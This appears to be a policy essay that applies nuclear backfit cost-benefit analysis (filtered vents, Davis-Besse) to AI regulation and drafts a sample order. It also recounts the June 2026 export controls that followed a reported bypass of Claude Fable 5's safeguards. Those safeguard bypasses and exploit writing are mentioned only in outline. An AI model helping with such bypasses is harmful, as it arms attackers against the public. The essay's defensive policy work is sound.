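In 1995 the NRC valued a statistical life at $3 million and estimated the cancer risk at 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem. The product is $2,190, which the agency rounded to $2,000. The NRC (2022) raised the value of a statistical life to $9.0 million in 2014 dollars and lowered its estimate of the cancer risk to 5.8 in 10,000, which gives the current figure of $5,200 per person-rem. The staff use $2,600 and $7,800 for sensitivity tests, and can use a higher figure for rare accidents that would expose some people to high doses.

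This method assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose. A collective dose of 400 person-rem counts the same whether 400 people receive 1 rem each or 4 million people receive a ten-thousandth of a rem each. Scientists disagree about whether the assumption holds for very small doses. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its radiation rules that would keep its current dose limits, which use the same assumption, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

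Suppose a backfit would lower the annual chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 at a reactor with 20 years left to run, and such an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem.

Dose averted = 1/100,000 × 20 × 2,000,000 = 400 person-rem

Value = 400 × $5,200 = $2.08 million

The benefits arrive over 20 years, so the NRC discounts them. It multiplies the yearly benefit, here $104,000, by (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ *r*, where *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the number of years. At a rate of 3% the multiplier is about 15.0, and the benefit falls to $1.56 million. At 7% it is about 10.8, and the benefit is $1.12 million. A backfit that cost $5 million would need some other large benefit, such as avoided property damage, to pass the test.

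### The filtered vents

Thirty-one US boiling water reactors had containments of two older designs, Mark I and Mark II. If such a reactor loses cooling, steam builds up inside the containment, and operators may have to open a vent to keep the containment from failing. At Fukushima, the operators could not work the vents successfully, and the containments failed.

The NRC's March 2012 order required more reliable vents, but not vents that would work after the fuel had started to melt. By then, opening a vent would release a lot of radioactive material along with the steam. The staff therefore considered two upgrades. Vents that could work in a severe accident would cost about $2 million per reactor, and the same vents with a filter to trap radioactive material would cost about $15 million.

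The staff estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident in which the upgrades would help. The reactors had 25 years left on their licences on average. A filter would lower the expected dose to people within 50 miles from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem a year. At the old price of $2,000 per person-rem and a 3% discount rate, that reduction was worth about $290,000.

| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Severe-accident vents | Vents with filters |
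|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
| Property off the site | 348 | 600 |
| Property on the site | 268 | 430 |
| **Total benefit** | **777** | **1,339** |
| Installation | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Operation | none estimated | 1,100 |
| Cost to the NRC | 27 | 27 |
| **Total cost** | **2,027** | **16,127** |

The filters would cost about twelve times their benefit, and the cheaper vents about 2.6 times theirs. Avoided property damage made up more than three-quarters of the filters' benefit, so the dollar value assigned to a person-rem had a limited effect on the total. At today's value of $5,200, with everything else unchanged, the total benefit of a filter would still be only about $1.8 million.

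The NRC staff then tried less favourable assumptions. When they made accidents ten times as likely, the benefits of the cheaper vents exceeded their cost by $5.7 million, but those of the filters were still $2.7 million below theirs. The filters' benefits exceeded their cost, by $353,000, only when the staff also doubled the price of a person-rem to $4,000. The staff also ran a pessimistic simulation in which the plant's own water trapped little of the radioactive material. The simulated economic damage was $33 billion, worth $11.6 million per reactor after allowing for the low chance of an accident. However, some of the people they consulted thought a filter might cost $30 million to $45 million.

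The staff recommended the filters anyway. They listed eleven considerations that they could not price, most of which favoured better vents. An earlier study had estimated a roughly 75% chance that a Mark I containment would fail once the fuel melted, so the safety of these reactors depended heavily on preventing a melt. Operators would also hesitate less to open a vent if they knew a filter would catch most of the release. The calculation had left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima. Most other countries with these reactors already had filters or planned to install them.

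The commissioners were apparently uneasy about this kind of argument. In January 2013 they asked the staff for a list of earlier backfit analyses that had relied on qualitative factors, including cases where the numbers alone had not justified the backfit, an NRC memorandum shows. On 19 March they directed the staff to issue an order within 60 days requiring the severe-accident vents. They left the question of filters to a rulemaking, with a final rule due by March 2017, according to an NRC press release. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear reported that Chairman Allison Macfarlane supported an order for filters, three commissioners preferred a rulemaking, and Kristine Svinicki voted against the order.

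The Commission therefore required an upgrade that failed the staff's best-estimate calculation by a factor of 2.6 and did not require one that failed by a factor of 12. Qualitative arguments seem to have been enough to make up for the smaller shortfall, which is within the staff's uncertainty about how often accidents happen. Using qualitative arguments this way is reasonable, though nobody stated it as a principle.

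The rulemaking went against the campaigners. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that the staff no longer recommended filters. A more detailed study had found that the accidents were less likely than estimated in 2012. Plants were already preparing to pump in water from outside during an accident, which would bring many of the same benefits. The study also found that some releases would bypass a filter.

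Even without filters, the risk of fatal cancer for people living near these reactors was already less than a tenth of the safety goal. The staff concluded that filters would not be a substantial safety improvement and that their cost would far exceed the calculated benefits, so the proposal failed both requirements. In 2012 the staff had estimated that a filter would cut the expected public dose by 80%, but the risk was already too small for that reduction to be enough. In August 2015 the commissioners voted three to one not to ask for public comment on filters, according to Senator Markey's office (2015), which called the vote a safety failure.

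Other countries required filters on much the same facts. Satorius suggested that those countries had only needed to show that filters would help in a severe accident, while the NRC also weighed how unlikely such an accident was. The study left out sabotage and terrorism. That may have been acceptable for a filter, but an AI regulator that left out deliberate attacks would have almost no benefits to count.

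### An AI example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A licensee runs a hosted model whose refusals have failed, but a classifier still stops most dangerous answers. The regulator wants to require better classifiers and closer account monitoring, which would cost the licensee $130 million over two years.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack as well as the NRC can estimate the chance of a core melting. The regulator can instead work backwards from the cost. The break-even probability is the reduction in the chance of an attack at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

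break-even probability = cost ÷ (deaths in the attack × value of a statistical life)

The NRC's value of $9.0 million per life is roughly $13 million after adjusting for inflation since 2014. At that value, an attack that killed 10,000 people would cost $130 billion. To break even, the requirement would have to lower the chance of such an attack over the two years by at least 1 in 1,000, for example from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Many people who study the risk would find a reduction of that size plausible.

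An attack that killed 50 people would cost $650 million, so the requirement would break even only if it lowered the probability of an attack by at least 20 percentage points. That is possible only if the chance of an attack using this one company's model was at least 20% to begin with, which very few people would believe. The two calculations differ only in the assumed size of the attack.

The other inputs matter less. If the regulator used $9.0 million per life, the break-even probability for the larger attack would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700. Discounting over two years hardly changes the result.

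The cost could matter more, because some classifiers cost a small fraction of what others do to run. If the licensee could meet the requirement for $13 million, the two break-even probabilities would fall to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. But a classifier that wrongly refuses 5,000 requests a day would do so about 3.65 million times over two years. If each wrong refusal wastes $10 of a user's time, that would add $36.5 million, more than a quarter of the original cost estimate.

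Deaths are only part of the harm. For the vents, avoided property damage made up most of the benefit, and an attack with a pathogen would close businesses as well as kill people. If the economic damage equalled the value of the lives lost, both break-even probabilities would halve. For a cyberattack that killed nobody but did $10 billion of damage, the break-even reduction in probability would be 1 in 77.

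The model's remaining time in use also matters. A filter on a reactor would have protected people for 25 years. If the AI company retired the model after six months, the new safeguards would protect the public for a quarter of the planned time, but most of the development money would already have been spent. The regulator should find out whether the company could use the same classifier on its next model, because the same spending could then provide several years of protection instead of six months.

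### When attackers can go elsewhere

The licensee can also argue that its safeguards save nobody if a blocked attacker gets equally good help from another model. If a share *s* of would-be attackers could and would switch to an equal substitute, the regulator has to divide the break-even probability by (1 − *s*).

| Deaths in the attack | No substitutes | Half of attackers switch | Nine-tenths switch |
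|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If half of the attackers would switch, the requirement must reduce the probability of an attack by twice as much, before accounting for switching, to justify its cost. If nine-tenths would switch and the attack would kill 50 people, no reduction is large enough, because the requirement would have to lower the probability by more than 100 percentage points.

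People who want a weapon recipe can try several companies' models in an afternoon, so each company can argue that a requirement imposed on it alone would not prevent an attack. Nuclear regulators do not face this problem, because radioactive material trapped by a filter at one plant does not escape from another. Suppose two licensees have equally capable models, and the same published attack works on both. If the regulator assesses either company alone, it finds that attackers would use the other, so the benefit is zero and the requirement fails the cost-benefit test. If it imposes the requirement on both, the cost doubles to $260 million, but attackers can no longer switch to the other company. The break-even probability for a 10,000-death attack is then 1 in 500.

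So the regulator should assess companies with similar models together. Allison and colleagues explain that the NRC already separates generic backfits, which apply to more than one facility, from plant-specific ones. But it did so for administrative reasons, not because one facility could substitute for another.

Assessing licensees together does not address open-weight models, which anyone can run without a licence. If the best of these are several months behind the frontier, a licensee's model may have no equal substitute today but several next year. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months and every attacker switches to it. The requirement then reduces the risk for only a quarter of the two years. If the danger is spread evenly over the two years, the break-even probability for the larger attack rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. This is a good reason for a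 regulator to act quickly, and a fairly good reason to prefer safeguards that the company can move to each new model.

Licensees are likely to exaggerate substitution, since they can easily claim that attackers have alternatives. Attackers may not know about an alternative, may lack the hardware to run a large model, or may get worse answers from a model after removing its safeguards. The regulator could reasonably require the licensee to name the substitute, then test whether it helps a novice as much as the licensee's model does. If no named model passes, the regulator should treat *s* as low.

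### Whether the test favours doing nothing

Critics of the cost-benefit test argue that it favours inaction when nobody understands the risk. A company can document the cost of a classifier to the nearest dollar, but the benefit depends on an attack that has never happened. An official who has to defend a number will tend to choose a cautious one, and a cautious estimate of a rare catastrophe is close to zero. The critics can point to the vents, where the staff had good reasons to distrust their own estimate, most of them favouring action, but the decision still followed the estimate.

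US law may be moving further in this direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to license and regulate "in a manner that is efficient" as well as safe. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, argue that courts will decide what "efficient" means now that they no longer defer to agencies, and will probably expect a cost-benefit analysis. They see a conflict between efficiency and adding extra layers of protection in case an estimate is wrong. They also point out that the NRC's usual risk estimates rely on data from existing reactors, and that new designs have little operating history. Frontier AI models have even less operating history than new reactor designs.

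The test applies only to improvements above adequate protection, so any bias towards inaction affects only those improvements. This limit is little help for AI until a regulator has settled what counts as adequate.

Break-even analysis is a better reply. The NRC staff's break-even chart for the filters plotted accident frequency against damage. It showed that the filters were worth buying only if accidents were roughly ten times as likely, or ten times as damaging, as the best estimate. In the AI example, a regulator that imposes the requirement has to say that it expects the requirement to lower the chance of a 10,000-death attack by at least 1 in 1,000. The company can dispute that claim and an outside expert can assess it, whereas without the calculation the two sides would be arguing about whether a risk was "serious".

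The calculation does not show whether the belief is reasonable, and it is open to abuse. An official can change the answer by a factor of 200 by assuming an attack that kills 10,000 people instead of 50. A regulator should therefore publish a range of attack sizes before it sees the company's cost estimate.

Much of the bias also comes from how an official handles the uncertainty. Suppose the regulator can't decide between the two sets of assumptions that gave opposite answers under a numerical risk limit, one with 20 serious attempts a year and the other with one every five years. Over two years, the model adds about 0.15 expected attacks under the first set and about 0.000015 under the second.

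If each attack would kill 1,000 people, a requirement that prevented all of the added attacks would break even at 0.01 expected added attacks. An official looking for a middle estimate might pick 0.0015, which is 100 times the relaxed figure and a hundredth of the alarming one. The requirement would then fail the cost-benefit test by a factor of nearly 7. But if the official thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, the expected number is their average, about 0.07, and the requirement passes by a factor of about 7. It would still pass narrowly if the official gave the alarming figure only a 1 in 10 chance of being right.

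Cost-benefit analysis can therefore favour action under deep uncertainty, and here it does so quite strongly. The usual mistake is to replace a very wide range of estimates with one in the middle. But somebody could also justify any requirement by assigning a small probability to an enormous catastrophe. The 2015 vents study is a warning against this, because the frequency of accidents turned out to be lower when the staff examined it more closely. A regulator should have to explain why the alarming view deserves the weight it gets, and reconsider as evidence arrives.

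Joslin and colleagues suggest saving effort on new reactors by starting with worst-case assumptions and refining them only if the design fails. An AI regulator could screen its own proposals in a similar way. It would assume frequent attempts, a large attack and no substitutes, and drop any requirement that still failed to justify its cost. Joslin and colleagues warn that worst-case costs are often too inflated for a meaningful analysis, so a proposal that passed would still need a proper estimate.

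The regulator can also start with a cheaper interim requirement. Factor 9 in the nuclear rule allows interim backfits if the agency justifies imposing them on that basis. Six months of extra account monitoring might cost the licensee $5 million. That would break even if it reduced the probability of a 10,000-death attack by about 1 in 26,000, and the monitoring would also show how many people are trying to get weapons help from the model.

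## Issuing the requirement: orders, deadlines and models already released

A regulator with legal grounds for a new requirement may have only months to impose it before the developer retires the model. The NRC can bind a single plant by order within days, accept a promise from the licensee, or write a regulation for the whole industry, which can take years.

### Five instruments

| Instrument | Speed | Hearing rights | Main legal risk |
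|---|---|---|---|
| Order to one licensee | Days or weeks, and it can bind at once | The licensee and others it harms normally have 20 days to ask for a hearing | Thin evidence, or the wrong ground for the backfit |
| Order to all licensees | About a year after Fukushima | The same, for every recipient | The finding may not fit every recipient |
| Rule | Usually years | Public comment, then a challenge in court | A court may reject the agency's reading of its statute |
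| Licence amendment | Whenever the licensee next asks for one | The licensee can contest a refusal, and outsiders may contest the request | The new condition may have too little to do with the request |
| Written commitment | Days | None | The agency cannot enforce it |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order that alleges a violation or describes a potentially hazardous condition. The licensee must answer under oath. If the order is a backfit, the agency must satisfy the backfit rule unless the licensee consents. An AI regulator would need the power to act on a hazardous condition alone, because a developer whose refusal training fails may have kept all its commitments.

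An order also changes how a licensee can appeal. Exelon could use the NRC's internal appeals in the Byron and Braidwood dispute because the agency had sent a letter rather than an order. In the 2020 draft guidelines, Benowitz and colleagues explain that a licensee cannot use those internal appeals to challenge an order. The licensee has to use the formal hearing process instead.

An industry-wide order has to allow for differences between plants. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), which required backup cooling after Fukushima, gave each licensee 20 days to object that it could not comply, that a requirement was unnecessary at its plant, or that compliance would break another rule. A licensee that thought a requirement would make its plant less safe had to propose another way to meet the same objective or a schedule for fixing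 the problem. Senior officials could relax the terms for good cause. An AI regulator could send a similar order to every developer that relied on a failed unlearning method, and a developer with a strong classifier could apply for relief.

The 2012 order applied only to the companies it named. More than seven years later, NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) extended the order's requirements to future applicants. An AI regulator could not wait that long, so it should probably issue orders to existing licensees and start writing a rule for new ones at the same time.

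A regulator can add requirements through a licence amendment when the developer asks for a change. The NRC may attach a new condition to an approval if the condition relates directly to the request and the staff could not approve the request without it. For example, Benowitz and colleagues explain that if a plant asks to change its emergency diesel generators, the staff cannot use the request to demand a higher fence. If the staff discover during the review that the existing licence does not give adequate protection, they must use the backfit process to correct that. Similarly, if an AI developer asks permission to let its model search the web, the regulator could require a classifier that screens what the model finds, but it would need a backfit to change the developer's fine-tuning service.

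Hearings can also delay amendments. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings on licensing applications often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months.

Written commitments are the quickest but weakest instrument. If a reactor owner drops a commitment, the NRC can send a notice of deviation and ask why, but it needs an order to make the owner comply. Benowitz and colleagues read the compliance exception as covering a commitment only if the licensee formally submitted it, the licence incorporates it, and it directly concerns how the licensee meets a requirement. A promise in an AI developer's blog post would therefore not qualify.

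A confirmatory order is a good compromise in which the licensee agrees to the terms and gives up its right to a hearing, and the NRC makes the terms binding. The terms can go beyond anything the agency previously required without counting as a backfit. An AI regulator could use such an order to get an enforceable requirement from a cooperative developer in a few days. The weakness of this approach is that the developer helps write the terms.

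### Orders that take effect at once

The recipient of an order can ordinarily challenge it before it takes effect, but the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the licensee wilfully broke the rules. Its regulations have allowed this since 1962. Members of Congress have also proposed emergency powers over AI.

Under NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the licensee can ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to suspend the order's immediate effect on the ground that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The licensee has to produce evidence first, but the NRC staff have to persuade the officer that the order is justified. The staff have five days to reply to the request, and the officer generally decides within 15 days.

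The order stays in force while the officer considers the request, and the officer has no power to pause it. Even if the officer sides with the licensee, the order continues until the commissioners have reviewed that decision.

The staff need "adequate evidence", which an NRC hearing board described in 2005 as reliable, probative and substantial, but less than a preponderance, so they can act before they can show that they are probably right. A paper showing that an attack works on another company's small model would probably count only as suspicion. If the regulator's own testers repeated the attack on the licensee's model and got dangerous answers, that should be enough.

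In an emergency, paragraph (a)(6) of the backfit rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets the NRC act first and document its reasons later. But it must still state in the order why the action cannot wait, and its staff may have to defend their evidence within days.

The paragraph also applies only to the compliance and adequate-protection exceptions, so a regulator must do the cost-benefit analysis before imposing an improvement that has to pass that test. If a model's refusals fail but the developer's classifier still provides adequate protection, the regulator has to either finish its analysis before requiring a fix or persuade the developer to consent.

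### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC came close to ordering FirstEnergy to shut down its Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The agency had learned that tubes passing through the lid of another plant's reactor vessel had cracked. In August it issued a bulletin asking the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel. It told the agency that an earlier shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

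*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reconstructs the decision. In mid-September the NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles. On 21 November the commissioners received a draft order to shut the plant. At the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary.

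The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

In March 2002, with the plant shut, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel lid. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through the cracked tubes and eaten down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

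That December, the NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, concluded that the delay was largely due to a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. The staff had a strong technical case for the order, but the official in charge told investigators he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. The staff had also accepted FirstEnergy's measures without fully understanding them or recording why. NRC (2003) reproduces the findings and the commissioners' reply.

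The commissioners accepted part of the criticism about records and called the other four findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if the operator could justify it. The agency's experts had all agreed that cracking posed no significant safety concern for those seven weeks, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about money.

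The commissioners were right about the cracks, but their defence is weaker on corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have anticipated it, because French plants had found the same problem during the previous decade. In a 1994 memo, the NRC had accepted that leaks could corrode the lid, but estimated that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. The staff had carefully estimated the hazard that prompted the bulletin but left out another with the same cause. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by investigating a published way around a model's refusals while assuming that the classifier behind them was working.

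The NRC had also relied on information from the company. A jury later convicted a former Davis-Besse employee of submitting false statements to the agency.

After the discovery, the NRC kept the plant shut with a confirmatory action letter, one of its weaker instruments. The letter, dated 13 March, listed the steps the agency expected, including NRC approval before a restart (NRC, 2002). Such letters are not enforceable, but Davis-Besse stayed closed until the agency approved its restart two years later. Voluntary commitments seem to work well if the company believes that an order would follow a refusal.

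### Setting a deadline from the risk of waiting

The inspector general found that the 31 December deadline had no scientific basis. It gave plants five months, which was practical, but the staff struggled to explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. A regulator can defend a date more easily if it has estimated the risk of waiting.

The NRC did this for Davis-Besse. It put the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious leak at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives an added risk of roughly 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven weeks from 31 December to 16 February, the agency calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000, although seven fifty-seconds of the annual figure is closer to 1 in 140,000.

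GAO compared this with the agency's guidance on relaxing a plant's technical specifications, which suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. Turning the calculation round gives a deadline:

longest delay = acceptable added risk ÷ added risk per year = (1/2,000,000) ÷ (1/18,500) ≈ 0.009 years

That is a little over three days. NRC officials replied that the risk was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion. They also thought it was so uncertain that its value was questionable.

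The same formula is close to useless for AI because the deadline it gives depends so heavily on the assumed risk. Suppose a regulator would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack during the delay. Under the alarming assumptions used earlier to test a numerical risk limit, the failed safeguard adds 7 percentage points to the annual risk, so the developer has about half a day to fix it. Under the relaxed assumptions, the developer has more than 13 years.

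A regulator can still compare schedules without knowing how often anyone attacks. It can count exposed days, meaning the number of days with no protection that would carry the same risk:

exposed days = *a* + (1 − *e*)(*T* − *a*)

Here *a* is the number of days before an interim measure starts, *T* is the number of days before the final fix, and *e* is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the interim measure stops.

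| Schedule | Exposed days |
|---|---|
| Final fix after 90 days, no interim measure | 90 |
| Interim measure after 2 days stops 90% of attacks; final fix after 90 days | 10.8 |
| The same interim measure; final fix after 45 days | 6.3 |
| The same interim measure, starting after 14 days; final fix after 90 days | 21.6 |
| Interim measure after 2 days stops only 20%; final fix after 90 days | 72.4 |

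Halving the time allowed for the final fix saves four or five exposed days, while a twelve-day delay in starting the interim measure adds nearly eleven. The regulator should therefore press hardest for a quick interim measure and can be fairly generous about the final deadline. But most of the benefit disappears if the interim measure turns out to be ineffective, so somebody has to test it in the first few days.

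The formula assumes a steady rate of attacks. Attempts probably rise once researchers publish a method, which would make the early days more dangerous than the formula implies. Anyone who gets a usable recipe before the fix will still have it afterward.

### Changing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time. The quickest step is to narrow access by refusing whole topics or limiting them to customers whose identity and work the developer has checked. This could take a day or two, but it would block many legitimate biologists.

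The developer can switch off its fine-tuning service just as quickly. This helps if the published attack depends on retraining, but not if it uses only prompts. Customers may already have fine-tuned copies on the developer's servers, so the regulator should make sure the developer disables or tests those too.

Adding a classifier takes longer if the company doesn't already have one, because the company has to build it and then have skilled people attack it. Once the classifier works, it can be cheap to run.

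Retraining is a limited remedy, because refusal training and most unlearning methods leave the knowledge in the model. Retraining can also disturb other safeguards, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests it based the licence on.

Finally, the company can withdraw the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Withdrawal stops ordinary users from misusing the model, but it also harms everyone who depends on it. Somebody could still steal the weights.

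### Open-weight models

None of these steps works on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but a person who wants the dangerous one will keep it. New duties under the licence can cover only the developer's later releases, the service it runs, and the support it provides, such as updates and fine-tuning tools. The regulator could also tell the developer to take down its download page, but this would do little if other sites already have copies.

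Since the early 1990s, the NRC has been able to issue orders to some unlicensed people, including those whose wilful misconduct causes a licensee to break the rules. An AI statute could go further and allow orders to cloud companies that host copies of a dangerous model, but those orders would not cover anyone running a copy on their own hardware.

The grounds for backfits in nuclear regulation are therefore of little use here. A backfit that cannot reach copies of a released model prevents very little harm, so it will rarely pass the cost-benefit test. A finding that the public lacks adequate protection would oblige the regulator to act, but no order could restore that protection.

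The regulator therefore has to do most of its work before the developer releases the weights. The 2012 Fukushima order, a useful precedent, gave plants already running a calendar deadline, while plants with combined licences that were not yet running had until the first loading of fuel to comply in full. An AI regulator could likewise treat the release of weights as the point after which new requirements come too late.

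The regulator could set three conditions before a developer releases a model's weights. The developer would have to show that the safeguard survives retraining by skilled testers, with a margin for better attacks in future. It would also have to run the model as a hosted service for a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that outsiders could look for failures while the developer could still fix them. Finally, the licence would let the regulator stop the release if new evidence appeared during that period.

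Developers will object that six months is a long time in AI and that researchers need the weights to study a model properly. The second objection is a good one, since many of the attacks that exposed weaknesses in unlearning needed access to the weights. The regulator could address this by requiring the developer to give vetted researchers the weights during the trial period, though this would carry some risk of a leak.

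### A sample order

The order below applies to the opening example, a hosted model that relied on refusal training. It assumes that the regulator set a 40-hour testing standard before granting the licence, has since repeated the attack on the licensee's own model, and has found that no other safeguard blocks the answers. It follows the structure of the 2012 NRC order but sets much shorter deadlines. If the interim step stops 90% of attacks, the schedule allows 7.8 exposed days.

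**Order modifying a licence, effective immediately**

1. Finding. The Regulator's testers used the published method on the Licensee's model from an ordinary account and removed its refusals in ten minutes. Two independent specialists judged that the answers would help a novice to make a biological weapon. No other safeguard blocked them. The Regulator does not allege that the Licensee has broken its licence.

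2. Legal ground. A model this capable must withstand 40 hours of skilled attempts to find a universal jailbreak. This model does not, so the public lacks adequate protection, and the Regulator has not considered cost in deciding to act. The order takes effect at once because anyone with an account can use the method. The Regulator will publish its full evaluation within 30 days.

3. Interim step. Within 48 hours, the Licensee must suspend fine-tuning of this model and disable altered copies on its servers. It must also stop the model from answering questions on the attached list of biology and chemistry topics, except for customers whose identity and profession it has checked. The Regulator will test these measures within a week. If they stop fewer than nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded before, the Licensee must suspend public access until they do.

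4. Final requirement. Within 20 days, the Licensee must submit a plan. Within 60 days, it must show that the model, as customers use it, withstands 40 hours of attack by testers whom the Regulator has approved. The testers must try unpublished attacks as well as the published one. The Licensee must also report how many harmless requests its safeguards refuse.

5. Choice of method. The Licensee may meet paragraph 4 with classifiers, restricted access, retraining or any combination of them. It may instead withdraw the model.

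6. Relief and hearing. Within 20 days, the Licensee may demand a hearing. It may also explain that it cannot comply, that a requirement is unnecessary, or that a requirement would make the public less safe, and propose another way to achieve the same protection. It may ask the hearing officer to set aside the order's immediate effect. The order stays in force in the meantime.

7. Lifting the order. The interim step ends when the Regulator confirms in writing that the model has met paragraph 4. The Regulator will decide within ten days of receiving the results, and if it does not, the Licensee may ask the hearing officer to end the interim step. The rest of the order ends when the Licensee permanently retires the model or when a general rule replaces the order. If new evidence shows that the finding in paragraph 1 was wrong, the Regulator will rescind the whole order.

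## The June 2026 US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest the US government has come to imposing new requirements on an existing frontier AI licensee is a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The department was responding to a reported way to bypass a hosted model's safeguards, and within hours Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. But the letter was an export control on products already on sale. No regulator had licensed either model as safe, so Commerce did not have to satisfy anything like the backfit rule.

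### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

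On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted officials. According to the Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

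Anthropic had not taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down when, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before it exported either model anywhere or released it to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

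The order's text did not restrict US citizens. Americans who wanted to misuse Fable 5 lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens.

### Two accounts of the dispute

The administration blamed the way Anthropic handled the report. A senior official told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant step. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning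 that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

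The two sides even disagree about when they first spoke. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while the company's source mentions only the call at 1 p.m. Phone records would settle when they spoke, but not the more important question of how dangerous the bypass was.

Anthropic has published far more evidence on that point. It later reported that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could reproduce the one exploit. One of those was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, which is awkward for a control meant to keep the capability from Chinese military intelligence. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the same bypass might have turned up worse vulnerabilities than those in Amazon's report. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified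 Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico, but that leaves open how much extra help the bypass gave.

### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. Lutnick then loosened the controls in two steps.

| Letter | What it did | Reason given | How the terms could change |
|---|---|---|---|
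| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign access to either model | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | In force "until further notice" |
| 26 June | Freed listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5 | Appropriate safeguards were in place | Lutnick could change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Removed the licence requirement for both models | Anthropic's steps and commitments | Commerce could reimpose controls |

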